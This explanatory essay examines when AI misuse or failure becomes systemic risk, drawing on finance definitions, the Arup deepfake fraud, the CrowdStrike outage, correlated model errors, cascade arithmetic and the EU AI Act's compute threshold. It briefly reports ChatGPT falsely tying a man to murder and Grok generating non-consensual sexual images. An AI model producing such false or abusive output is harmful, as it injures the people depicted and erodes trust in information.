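# When AI misuse or failure becomes a systemic risk to institutions and markets

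## What separates a local harm from a systemic one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm when people misuse it or when it fails. Most of that harm is local, meaning that it stays with the people or firms directly hit. A fraudster empties one account, or a faulty program turns away one applicant, and banks, courts and employers carry on as before. Systemic harm spreads through a system such as payments, markets, elections or courts, or stops it from doing its job. Economists developed the idea of systemic risk, the risk of such harm, to explain banking crises, and legislators, AI companies and researchers have since applied it to AI. They disagree about whether the danger begins with what an AI model can do or with how heavily institutions rely on AI.

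A fraud against Arup, a British engineering and design firm with more than 18,000 staff, is a good example of local harm. In early 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office joined a video call with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024) reports that, according to police, the fraudsters had impersonated everyone on the call except the victim. They used deepfakes (synthetic imitations of real people) made from video and audio on YouTube. The employee sent them HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers. *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) quotes an Arup spokesperson as saying that the fraud had affected neither the firm's financial stability nor its operations.

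Suppose such calls became so common and convincing that finance departments across a country stopped trusting payment instructions. Suppliers would wait for their money while clerks rang back to confirm every invoice, and firms short of cash would start to miss their own payments. The fraudsters might have stolen less in total than they took from Arup, but people would be afraid to make legitimate payments, and that would cause most of the harm.

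### The definition from finance

The classic case of systemic risk is the bank run. In the 1930s, the collapse of local banks set off further failures across the financial system. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the concept through the financial literature of the 1980s and 1990s and into European law after the 2008 crisis. It cites several definitions, including one by the economists George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, who describe systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts".

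A more exact definition came out of the 2008 crisis. The G20 group of large economies wanted a way to tell which financial institutions and markets mattered to everyone. In response, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, produced *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It defines a systemic event as a disruption to the flow of financial services that is caused by "an impairment of all or parts of the financial system" and could have "serious negative consequences for the real economy", which means the making and buying of goods and services. A sharp rise in the cost of financial services counts as a disruption even if they remain available.

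Under this definition, trouble among banks is not systemic if nobody outside finance suffers. Even a painful fall in share prices that leaves households poorer and makes them spend less is not systemic as long as financial services keep flowing. It becomes systemic if it weakens banks so much that they cut their lending. The underlying problem is what economists call an externality. Each bank weighs its own risks against its own returns and has little reason to consider the harm its failure would do to everyone else.

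The staff of the three bodies proposed judging how much an institution matters by its size, how easily others could take over its services, and its links with other institutions. Arup rates very low on all three. It designs buildings and does not move other people's money, and no bank depends on it to settle accounts.

The staff declined, however, to draw a sharp line between systemic and non-systemic institutions. A small lender can fail without consequence in a calm year, but the same failure during a panic may lead depositors to doubt every lender like it. Small institutions can also matter as a group if they fall into distress together. Surrounding conditions may likewise determine whether an AI-enabled fraud or a faulty model is dangerous, in which case nobody could tell by inspecting the model alone.

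### From banks to elections

The idea of systemic risk had begun to be applied outside finance before the 2008 crisis. In *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, applied it to health, transport, the environment and telecommunications, as "the systems on which society depends". The European Union later extended it to democracy. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess systemic risks, including harm to civic discourse and elections. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, notes that some countries count both the financial system and the electoral system as critical infrastructure, so an AI system that disrupted an election there would fall into the same category as one that disrupted a bank.

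In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023) illustrates the difference. If prosecutors wrongly charge someone because of a biased face-recognition system, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across people who share a characteristic, such as skin colour. Societal harm is damage to something that no individual owns, such as the democratic process or the rule of law, and Smuha holds that it cannot be reduced to the other two. The distinction matters because the usual remedies start with an injured person who complains or sues, and there may be no such person when an election has gone wrong.

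*The Last Vote* (2025) draws a similar distinction for AI and democracy. It separates fraud against individuals from coordinated attacks on democratic institutions, and unfair treatment of one person from the exclusion of whole communities from political life. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the example of automated welfare decisions to describe how an institution might decay without any attack. In this example, officials defend the system because admitting its faults would damage their legitimacy. Claimants give up or resist piecemeal, and as fewer people argue, officials hear less about what is wrong, which makes the next round worse.

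Systemic harm is harder to identify in a democracy than in finance, where regulators can measure whether payments settle and what credit costs. Hacker and colleagues report complaints from other legal scholars that financial regulators work from fairly explicit mandates and indicators, whereas the EU's digital laws leave "systemic risk" so open that applying it becomes a political choice. One way to recover some precision is to specify what an institution is supposed to do, then ask whether it has stopped doing it. An election does its job if eligible people can vote, officials count the votes correctly, and the losers have good reason to accept the result. A forged video that embarrasses a candidate does not by itself prevent any of that.

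### Which features make a harm systemic?

Hacker and colleagues compared definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and found four recurring features. The harm reaches a large part of the system. It can exceed the sum of individual losses because a social or institutional function collapses. It may be irreversible. It spreads through connections too complex to predict fully, so a small fault can set off others. The financial definition puts more weight on a fifth feature, the loss of a service that people outside the system depend on.

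The five features are not equally important. Irreversibility cannot be essential, since the 2008 crisis was systemic even though banks later resumed lending. Scale is not sufficient either. A fraud that took $100 from each of ten million people would cost a billion dollars, about forty times the loss at Arup, but if the victims went on using their banks and cards, the harm would be collective and very large without being systemic. Loss of function and spread mostly determine whether a harm is systemic, and the other features indicate how bad the result would be.

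The number of deaths is a poor guide for the same reason. If banks could not settle payments for a week, that might kill no one directly. On the scale that Perset and Aranda propose, an event is a "serious AI incident" if it causes either a single death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Their highest grade, "AI disaster", applies when an event disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. Such an event can be localised. The test is whether the people affected can cope, which depends on them as much as on the AI.

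Hacker and colleagues also sort systemic risks by where they arise, and distinguish four levels:

- **A single model.** Many organisations adopt the same model, and its errors turn up in all of them. A leading language model with a bias could distort hiring, lending and content moderation together.
- **Several models.** Developers train different models on similar data or designs, so the models go wrong in similar ways. In a market under stress, they might all sell at once.
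- **A model within a platform.** A platform's reach multiplies what the model produces. The example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which generated sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale.
- **A model within an institution.** Police, courts or banks build a model into their decisions. Software that predicts crime from biased records sends officers back to the same districts, and the bias becomes entrenched.

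Even at the first of these levels, the risk depends on how much a model is used as well as on its ability, since a biased model that nobody used would distort nothing. Hacker and colleagues therefore criticise the EU AI Act for tying its legal definition of systemic risk to the most advanced models.

They treat ChatGPT's false claim connecting a Norwegian man to the murder of children as a grave harm to him, but not necessarily a systemic one if such cases remain exceptional. In their view, false output becomes systemic when there is so much of it that people lose trust in their sources of information, including evidence in court. That distinction is sensible, but they apply it generously. All three cases they examine (discrimination at scale, false output and environmental damage) count as systemic, so the test is not much help in deciding which risks deserve attention first. For false output,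 they argue mostly from how many people might see it to what might then happen to public trust. They do not measure whether any court or newspaper has become less able to do its work.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024), the broadest survey of the field, identifies 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 contributing sources. It is based on a rapid review of 86 documents, selected from 1,781 search results across three academic databases. The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare.

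These categories are a useful summary of what academics worry about, but they mix different kinds of things. Democracy is an institution, while irreversible change is a property that damage to any institution might have. The economy category groups financial instability with job losses, inequality and the exploitation of workers, although a bank run and a slow rise in inequality have different causes and need different remedies. This mix comes partly from the definition of systemic risk. Uuk and colleagues adopted the AI Act's wording, which they take to cover large-scale threats to society, and they point out that finance uses the term more narrowly, for the collapse of a connected system. They also say they did not assess how plausible any of the risks are, so a risk discussed in many papers may still be unlikely.

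### Misuse, failure and structure

How far a harm reaches is a separate question from what caused it. People usually divide the causes into misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, and failure, where an AI system does harm that nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division focuses attention on the last step in a chain of causes, the malicious person or faulty system, and misses how technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. They called the missing part structural risk.

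Zwetsloot and Dafoe use railways as a historical example of structural risk. On one prominent but still debated interpretation, European railway timetables before the First World War forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the cause of a danger is structural if the danger would stay about the same even if one person behaved better. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

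What looks like an ordinary accident can also have structural causes. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with its rivals. The company's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project at the time.

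Later writers have tended to call this third cause "systemic". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment, though it allows that the categories overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and locates systemic risk in the interaction of AI systems with society rather than in the failure of any one system. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Systemic Risks* compares this with the 2008 crisis, which no single bank caused but in which the decisions of many institutions together endangered the financial system.

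The comparison is fair, but this use of "systemic" can be confusing because in finance the word describes an effect, whatever its cause. A criminal who shut down a national payment system would cause systemic harm through misuse. The table therefore separates cause from reach. Its local examples all happened, while the systemic ones are hypothetical.

| Cause | Local harm | Systemic harm |
|---|---|---|
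| Misuse | Fraudsters imitate Arup's managers and take $25.6 million | Attackers disable the system through which a country's banks pay one another |
| Failure | ChatGPT falsely connects one man to a murder | A model on which most lenders rely breaks down, and lending stops |
| Structure | Engineers under pressure switch off a car's emergency brake, and one person dies | Traders adopt similar models, each working as designed, and all sell together |

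The remedies differ by row. Police can pursue attackers, and engineers can repair a faulty model. The last row involves neither, so only a change in the rules or incentives that all the traders face would help.

### A single blow or accumulating damage

Systemic harm can also arrive suddenly or build up gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes both possibilities for the most extreme case, existential risk, which means human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. The familiar version, which the paper calls decisive, is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an AI far more capable than people. Under the accumulative hypothesis, catastrophe results from "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions" that wear down society's resilience until a trigger, which can be modest, causes a collapse.

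Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a thought experiment set in 2040. Forged content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices and attack power grids through them, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilisation alone, but each leaves society less able to deal with the others. Kasirzadeh describes a mechanism but does not estimate how likely the scenario is or specify where the critical thresholds would lie.

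A single blow or accumulating damage can also harm a smaller system, such as a bank or an electoral system. A cyberattack that stopped a bank's payments overnight would be a single blow. Years of fraud that taught people to distrust every message from their bank would be accumulating damage, and an ordinary rumour might then be enough to start a run. On this view, enough local harms can change how the whole system responds to the next one. Uuk and colleagues found that the literature mostly describes systemic risks from AI as cumulative effects, closer to climate change than to sudden accidents.

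A serious objection to the accumulative view is that institutions also repair themselves. A firm that loses money to a deepfake can start checking payment instructions by a separate channel, and its competitors can copy the precaution without suffering the loss. Damage accumulates only if it outpaces repair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but assumes that the overall trend is towards fragility. Whether that holds for a particular institution is an empirical question, and it is hard to test because a decade without a crisis is consistent with both a resilient system and a fragile one that has not yet met its trigger. Measuring resilience directly would give better evidence, for example by tracking whether each recovery takes longer than the last or whether fewer alternatives remain when a supplier fails.

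### Four questions for every pathway

People have proposed many routes by which AI might do systemic harm, through cyberattacks, bank runs, automated trading, elections and much else. The evidence for them is uneven, and it helps to put the same questions to each. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind, by model capabilities, actual incidents and the settings in which people apply AI. On those measures, crime and other misuse, threats to the integrity of information, and risks to critical systems already stand out. Judging whether a harm could become systemic takes two further steps, and the full set of questions is this:

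1. Has anyone shown that AI has the capability?
2. Has harm occurred?
3. Is there a route by which the harm would spread?
4. What would stop it?

A demonstrated capability is weaker evidence than an actual loss. Perset and Aranda separate the two, using "incident" for an event that has led to harm and "hazard" for one that could plausibly do so, including near misses. But systemic events are rare, so the absence of past harm is only mildly reassuring. A banking system can look sound for decades before a crisis.

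Harm spreads when something connects the first victim to others. The connection might be a debt, a shared supplier or model, or a belief, as when depositors see another bank fail and wonder about their own. Without such a connection, even a frightening capability produces only local harm, though perhaps a great deal of it. Defences can also determine whether harm stays local. IMF, BIS and FSB staff observed that sound arrangements for settling payments and winding up failed banks reduce the damage that one failure does to other institutions.

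In the Arup case, the answer to the first two questions is clearly yes. The imitation overcame the employee's initial suspicions, and the employee sent the money. On the third, the firm's own operations were unaffected, and there is no sign that the loss passed to its banks or clients. The employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office in Britain after the fifteenth transfer, so an earlier check could have stopped it.

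## How does one failure or attack spread through a whole system?

The fraud at Arup stayed local because nothing carried the firm's loss to anyone else. Harm can spread when many institutions rely on the same supplier, software or model and fail together (common exposure), when one institution's failure causes others to fail (a cascade), or when people lose confidence in sound institutions. Speed makes all three worse because people have less time to stop the harm. Finance had these problems long before AI, so the question is what AI adds to each.

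### Common exposure

If twenty banks each have a 1 per cent chance of an outage in a given week, they will have 0.2 outages a week on average, or one every five weeks. If the outages are also independent, meaning that an outage at one bank doesn't change the chance of an outage at another, the chance that ten or more banks fail in the same week is about 2 in 10¹⁵. This is the number of ways to pick ten banks out of twenty (184,756) times the chance that a particular ten fail while the other ten keep running (0.01¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰), plus the tiny chances of eleven or more failures. Such a week would happen on average once in a period hundreds of times the age of the universe.

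Twelve of the banks now move to one supplier, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing each week. When it fails, all twelve banks fail. The expected number of outages is still 0.2 a week (12 × 0.01 for the supplier's customers plus 8 × 0.01 for the rest). No bank has become less reliable, and an inspector who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong. But the chance that all twelve fail together is now 1 per cent a week, or about once every two years.

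The supplier may well be more reliable than what the banks used before. If it fails only one week in a thousand, expected outages drop by more than half, to 0.092, and each bank has made a sensible choice. But all twelve banks will still have an outage at the same time about once every nineteen years.

The example assumes that the supplier's customers have no backup and no other cause of outages. The failure would barely affect a bank that could switch to a substitute within minutes. But backups can also be a common exposure. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* (Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, 2024), a Bank of England staff paper, points out that several firms may plan to fall back on the same spare capacity, which may be too small to serve them all at once. The case with independent failures is also too optimistic, because banks with different suppliers may still use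 the same operating system or power grid.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the software on those machines expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21. The mismatch made the software read memory it should not have, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike's product uses machine learning to detect attacks, but an ordinary programming error caused the crashes.

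Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices. The disruption was still widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services. Airlines cancelled about 5,000 flights that day, and the crash also disrupted banks, hospitals and broadcasters. CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* reported an estimate by Parametrix, an insurance services company, that the outage would cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion.

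CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but millions of machines had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. More than 97 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were running again five days later, and about 99 per cent by 29 July. The speed of recovery depended partly on the customer. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights over several days, while other American carriers soon returned to normal.

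The CrowdStrike outage did not become a financial crisis. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, saw "minimal consumer harm". The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* attributes this partly to preparation, since firms that had already listed their most important services and what each one needed knew what to restore first. Adeney and colleagues say that the quick resolution kept the outage from threatening financial stability. It probably also helped that no attacker was adapting to the engineers' repairs, and that a blank screen gave nobody reason to think a bank had lost its depositors' money.

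The outage was therefore a very large common-exposure failure that the financial system absorbed. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages, so that a fault should show up on a few machines before it reaches the rest. In the twenty-bank example, the equivalent would be for the supplier to update its software at one bank and wait before updating it at the other eleven.

AI can add to common exposure in two ways. The simpler one is that many institutions come to depend on the same AI companies as suppliers. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that reliance on a few providers could create systemic risk, especially if customers could not switch quickly (Payment Expert, 2025). The dependence may be hard to see. A bank might buy a fraud detector from one company and a customer-service chatbot from another without realising that both run on the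 same model. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, warns in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that official registers of suppliers may miss such links further down the chain.

AI can also help attackers exploit existing exposures. The IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI threatens financial stability mainly by increasing the scale of attacks, more than by creating new types. If AI finds a flaw in software that most banks use, attackers can try to exploit it at all of those banks within a short period. In the example, this would raise the shared supplier's chance of failure above 1 per cent, and the damage would depend on how many banks used it.

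### Different models, same mistakes

Choosing a different AI model from its competitors could reduce a bank's exposure to an outage, but it may not protect the bank from errors, because different models can be wrong in the same way. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers coming to use the same algorithm, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

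*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even in normal times, not only when something unusual happens, as in the farming analogy. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor that gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

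If both firms use the vendor's list, the second to hire has to take the vendor's second choice. If each firm makes its own list, the second benefits from a fresh judgement, and both get their first choice whenever their top candidates differ. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some level of accuracy at which the algorithm is more accurate than the human evaluators and each firm does best to use it whatever the other does, yet the two firms together hire worse people than if both had relied on their own judgement. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow all the traffic.

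The proof shows that such a level of accuracy exists but does not measure how much the firms lose at that level. An algorithm that was almost always right would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in a related model of hiring, and concludes that monoculture in that model does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Slightly worse hiring would not be systemic harm in any case. The older worry about unusual conditions is more relevant to financial stability. Cecchetti and Lumsdaine, in *AI and Systemic Risk*, observe that AI struggles with events that have little precedent because it relies on past data. If most lenders trained their models on the same calm years, the models might all underestimate losses in the same recession.

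*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how similar the errors of different models are. The researchers used the answers that models had given to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Whenever two models both got a question wrong, they checked whether the models had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
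|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company tended to agree more. More accurate models also tended to agree more, even when their companies and designs differed, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

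They also simulated a job market in which twenty firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random and independently, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got no interview. The comparison with random ranking makes the models look worse than they are, because sensible human recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable.

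A similar objection applies to the leaderboard results. Two models may both fail a question simply because it is hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. (Garg had worked on the earlier measurements and Raghavan on the original hiring model.) The apparent correlation between models shrank a great deal, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

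Jo and colleagues demonstrate a weakness in the correction. They can only estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so the method will count a blind spot shared by all the models as a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement, but it appeared once they added other companies' models for comparison. They conclude that they cannot yet tell whether the models are truly alike or the questions are just hard.

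The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging systemic risk. If twelve lenders' models all misjudge the same kind of loan, the lenders lose money together, whether the models share a flaw or such loans are hard to assess. Buying models from different developers would help if the lenders' models share a flaw that others lack, but would do little if the loans are hard for any model to assess. Exam questions also differ greatly from lending decisions, and neither paper measured losses at any institution.

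### Cascades

In a cascade, institutions fail one after another, whereas common exposure hits many of them at the same moment. When one bank cannot pay on time, a second bank is left short of cash and fails to pay a third. For example, on 18 July 2024, the day before the CrowdStrike outage, a fault at Swift, a messaging service for banks, stopped settlement in Britain's high-value payment system for four hours. The payments all went through by the end of the day, and the chain ended there. The FCA found another short chain in the CrowdStrike outage, in which some of the firms that went down were providing services to other regulated firms.

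A simple calculation shows why some chains end quickly and others do not. Suppose that each failure causes R others on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. While R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the expected damage grows until someone intervenes or few institutions are left to fail. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for the number of people each patient infects.

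Now suppose that better AI makes attackers 10 per cent more successful at turning one failure into the next:

| System | R before | Expected failures | R after | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely connected | 0.5 | 2 | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| Near the limit | 0.9 | 10 | 0.99 | 100 |

The same gain in capability adds 0.2 failures in one system and 90 in the other. Tests of the AI model would give the same result in both cases, so nobody could predict the outcome from those tests alone.

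The formula assumes an endless supply of equally connected institutions and a constant R. None of these assumptions holds in real networks. A network of twenty banks can have at most twenty bank failures. Some institutions also have far more connections than others, so an average like R can mislead. If one failure in ten brings down nine other firms and the rest bring down none, R is 0.9, even though nine in ten failures don't spread. Regulators could see many failures that don't spread and conclude that the system is much safer than it is.

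Failures can also combine. A bank that could survive one borrower's collapse might not survive three. R changes as people react. A central bank lowers it by lending to firms that are short of cash, while frightened firms may raise it. Adeney and colleagues give the example of a firm that suspects a cyberattack on one of its partners and disconnects to protect itself. That may be prudent for the firm, but it can interrupt service to its customers and to other institutions. The formula explains why there is a tipping point, but using it to forecast where that point lies in an actual financial system would be a mistake.

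A failure spreads less when the firms that depend on the victim have alternatives. In November 2023, criminals used ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) to attack ICBC Financial Services, an American broker that handled trades in US government bonds for other firms. The attack caused some disruption in one of the world's most important markets, but the effect was limited because traders had several other ways to do business.

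AI could raise R by helping an attacker move from one system to the next. The ESRB says advanced models can speed up several steps of an attack, including finding weaknesses, combining minor ones into a serious one, and moving deeper into a network after the first break-in. Even unsophisticated attacks could raise R if there were enough of them. The ESRB notes that financial stability has relied on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. A bank already dealing with one intrusion has less staff time and money to cope with a partner's failure.

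AI can also lower R by helping defenders spot unusual behaviour and cut off infected machines. The ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to benefit more in the long run. This is a judgement about how quickly institutions will adapt, based mainly on past changes in technology.

### Loss of confidence

Harm can also spread between institutions that owe each other nothing and share no software. When one institution is in trouble, people who cannot tell whether another has the same weakness may withdraw their money from it, refuse to trade with it or demand payment in advance. If enough people do this, they can cause a sound institution to fail, as in a bank run.

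A small problem may spread through a whole system by undermining confidence. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* says that disruption at individual firms can lead to a widespread loss of confidence in the system. Adeney and colleagues add that a series of minor incidents might be enough, even at firms that are not individually important. The ESRB describes a hypothetical case in which criminals use AI to attack small banks and cryptocurrency firms. The wider financial system absorbs the losses at first, but the attacks bankrupt some of the cryptocurrency firms and customers lose confidence in that part of the market. The ESRB does not estimate how likely this is.

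AI creates more possible incidents, makes false reports of them easier to produce, and may make real ones harder to interpret. When a cash machine breaks, customers of other banks have little reason to worry, but if a bank's AI system starts approving bad loans or moving money wrongly, outsiders may not know which other banks use the same model or have the same fault. Cecchetti and Lumsdaine suggest that the complexity of AI could set off runs in this way when users discover a flaw or see unexpected behaviour.

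The evidence that failures spread through panic is weaker than the evidence for common exposure, because it depends on how people would react to events that have not happened. The CrowdStrike outage gives some grounds for optimism, since it visibly disrupted high-street banks without causing customers to panic. But CrowdStrike identified the cause within hours, and it had nothing to do with any bank's finances. A fault inside an AI model might take much longer to explain.

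### Speed beyond human reaction

Stopping any of these processes takes time, because someone has to notice the problem, work out what it is, get permission to act and then respond. Suppose that each failure causes two more, and that staff need eight hours to stop the spread. If each round of failures takes four hours, there is time for two rounds, and 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 institutions fail. If each round takes one hour, there is time for eight rounds, and 511 institutions fail. The difference comes entirely from the speed of the spread. Speed matters little if each failure causes an average of only 0.5 more, because the expected total stays below two in either case.

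AI appears to be shortening the time available to respond. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's estimate that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they broke into to others on the same network, 65 per cent less than a year earlier. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its figure covers movement within one organisation, not between banks. The ESRB reports that the time institutions have to repair a newly discovered software flaw is falling from weeks to hours. In markets, automated traders could all sell at once (herding) before anyone had decided whether to intervene.

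Adrian and colleagues recommend automating the defence, with human oversight, but this has its own dangers. A program that disconnects a bank at the first sign of an attack will sometimes respond to a false alarm, leaving the bank's customers no better off than if the attack had been real. Rushed software repairs can also cause outages, and the ESRB cites CrowdStrike's faulty update to show how far such a disruption can reach.

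Another response is to build more slack into the system. On 14 August 2023, a technical fault stopped the Bank of England's main settlement system, which handles over £700 billion on an average day, for six hours. The Bank expects critical payments to go through by the end of the day they are due, and because the system came back at lunchtime, staff cleared the backlog by mid-afternoon. If payments had been due within seconds, the same fault would have caused many missed payments. A few spare hours may not be enough if an attack corrupts data. The Bank's 2022 cyber stress test found that institutions might then be unable to make critical payments by the end of the day, and that trying to do so could make matters worse.

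## Where do laws set the threshold?

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on the AI model, although how far a failure spreads depends largely on the connections between institutions. The European Union's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois all use a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation, to identify models whose developers have extra duties. The American laws address "catastrophic risk", while the EU law addresses "systemic risk", a term that has a different meaning there than in finance.

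### The EU's definition

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues find three conditions in the definition, and a risk must meet all of them to count as systemic.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can competently do many different tasks. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A program that only detects card fraud is therefore outside the definition, no matter how many banks rely on it.

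The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". If "market" means only commerce, damage to public debate might not count. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading, in which the Union market includes the rights that EU law protects within it, but they admit the wording does not settle the question.

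Finally, the harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from a model's developer, to the companies that build it into products, to their customers. This describes common exposure well, but not a bank run, which can spread without shared software.

The word "specific" is the hardest to interpret. Hacker and colleagues conclude, with some reluctance, that it covers a risk if the most advanced models make that risk significantly greater. If it covered only risks that no other models pose, hardly any would qualify, because older models can also help people commit fraud or break into computers. Almost any risk would qualify under a reading that covered everything the most advanced models can do, including writing ordinary text.

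Under that reading, a smaller risk can qualify as systemic while a larger one does not. Suppose an attack on a payment system has a 10 per cent chance of success with an older model and an 11 per cent chance with the newest. The risk might not be systemic under the Act, because the newest model adds little. If the chances were 0.1 and 1 per cent, the tenfold increase would make the risk much more likely to qualify, even though a central bank would have more reason to worry about the first case.

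### The line at 10²⁵ operations

The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high-impact" capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model, given its capabilities, presents no systemic risk.

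A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the words and parts of words that the model learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

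6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is 10 per cent below the line. With 17 trillion tokens the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁵, and the presumption would apply, although the two models would probably differ very little in ability.

The amount of computation also depends on the model's design. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula includes only that fraction. A model with 600 billion parameters that used 40 billion for each token would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. It would be six times as large as the first model but need less than half the computation.

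The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as an initial way to capture the most advanced models. But computation is only a proxy for ability, and better training methods make it a weaker one. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, developers could match a model at the threshold with 5 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three. The law firm Pinsent Masons discussed this problem in connection with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for efficient training. A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models. It can also catch models that are no longer near the frontier, because developers with more computing power can push quite ordinary models above the threshold.

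Computation used after the initial training creates another difficulty. Some of it is further training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training program reinforces what worked. A legislator can include this in the total. But a model can also do better when its user lets it reason for longer or runs many copies at once, and that computation is not training.

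A model with 100 billion parameters uses roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token. An attacker who asks it for 1,000 tokens of advice uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Another attacker who runs 1,000 copies, each writing a million tokens, uses 2 × 10²⁰, a million times as many. The second attacker might find a weakness that the first missed. The model's training total is 9 × 10²⁴ operations in both cases.

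Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. The Commission's edition of the law, current to 27 July 2026, still has the original figure.

### Reach as a second route

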